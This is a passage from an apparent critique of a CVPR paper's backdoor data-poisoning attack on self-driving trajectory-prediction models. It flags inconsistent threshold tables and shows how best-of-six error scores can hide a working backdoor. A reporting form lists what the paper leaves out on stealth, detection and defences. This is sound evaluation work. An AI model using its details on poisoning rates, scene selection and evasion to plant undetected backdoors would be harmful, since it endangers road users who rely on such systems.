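At the standard thresholds of 0.5 m and 1 m, this table gives 91.11% for clean accuracy and 95.30% for attack success, while the main paper gives the reverse. Clean accuracy should fall as its threshold gets smaller, and attack success should fall as its threshold gets larger. Both columns do this under their printed headings, so swapping the headings wouldn't fix the problem. The mistake must be somewhere else, and the table can't show how sensitive the main results are to the thresholds until the researchers correct it.

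A better way to report these results is to plot the share of scenes whose error grew by more than a given threshold, for every possible threshold. One curve for clean scenes and one for triggered scenes would replace both metrics, and readers could apply their own thresholds.

### Errors that count only the best path

Scores that count only the predicted path closest to the true one can hide a working backdoor. Suppose a model predicts six paths for a nearby car, and a trigger turns five of them into false right turns while the sixth still goes straight. If the car goes straight, the best-of-six error hardly changes and the attack counts as a failure. But a self-driving car that plans around the most likely path may well brake for a turn that never happens.

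Messaoud and colleagues measured how far an unpoisoned model's predictions were from the false braking response. When the model predicted five candidate paths, the average error was only 3.3 m, less than the single-path model's 3.5 m error on clean data. The unpoisoned model had never learned the attacker's response, but one of its five paths often came fairly close to it.

The CVPR paper labels its errors only as ADE and FDE, without specifying whether they are best-of-six. Its clean errors, such as 0.71 m and 1.08 m for LaneGCN, match the best-of-six scores that researchers usually publish for these models, so its attack results are probably best-of-six as well. A fair comparison would report the best-of-several error, the error of the most likely path, and the probability that the model gives to the attacker's response.

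### A reporting form

The form below lists what a reader needs to judge a stealth claim or compare it with another. The entries describe the CVPR paper's main attack on HiVT, which uses MMTransformer as the surrogate. "Gap" means that neither the paper nor its supplement reports the information.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Poisoned scenes look natural and their labels seem correct |
| Reviewer, and what the reviewer sees | Gap |
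| Attacker's access | Can alter the training data; can't see the victim's model or control its training |
| Dataset | Argoverse: 2 s of past motion, 3 s of future, 10 Hz |
| Poisoning rate | 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Gap: rates below 5% |
| Choice of scenes | Largest gradients; random choice lowers success to 86.12% |
| Edits | Past and future path of the vehicle nearest the self-driving car; road layout; other paths on the altered lanes |
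| Error without the trigger (ADE) | 0.66 m for the clean model, 0.75 m for the poisoned one |
| Error with the trigger (ADE) | 3.67 m for the poisoned model. Gap: clean model on the same scenes |
| Clean accuracy | 95.30% at 0.5 m (91.11% in the threshold table) |
| Attack success | 91.11% at 1 m (95.30% in the threshold table). Gap: share of untriggered scenes that also pass 1 m |
| Number of candidate paths scored | Gap |
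| Variation between training runs | Gap |
| Physical plausibility | Bicycle model limits the altered path. Gap: independent check with hit and false alarm rates |
| Fit with the road | Label follows the altered lanes by design. Gap: comparison with the unaltered map |
| Human reviewers | Gap |
| Anomaly detectors | Gap |
| Poisoned and clean scenes flagged by data cleansing | Gap |
| Attack success after a defence | 88.52% with clipping and noise; 88.39% with smoothing |
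| Model's activations | t-SNE plot for a different model, AgentFormer. Gap: any measure of separation |
| Harmlessly edited control scenes | Gap |
| Clean scenes chosen by the same rule | Gap |
| Rare but genuine manoeuvres | Gap |
| Crude attack to check that each defence works | Undisguised version, for smoothing only (64.12% success) |
| Adaptive tests | Gap |
| Hit rate plotted against attack success | Gap |
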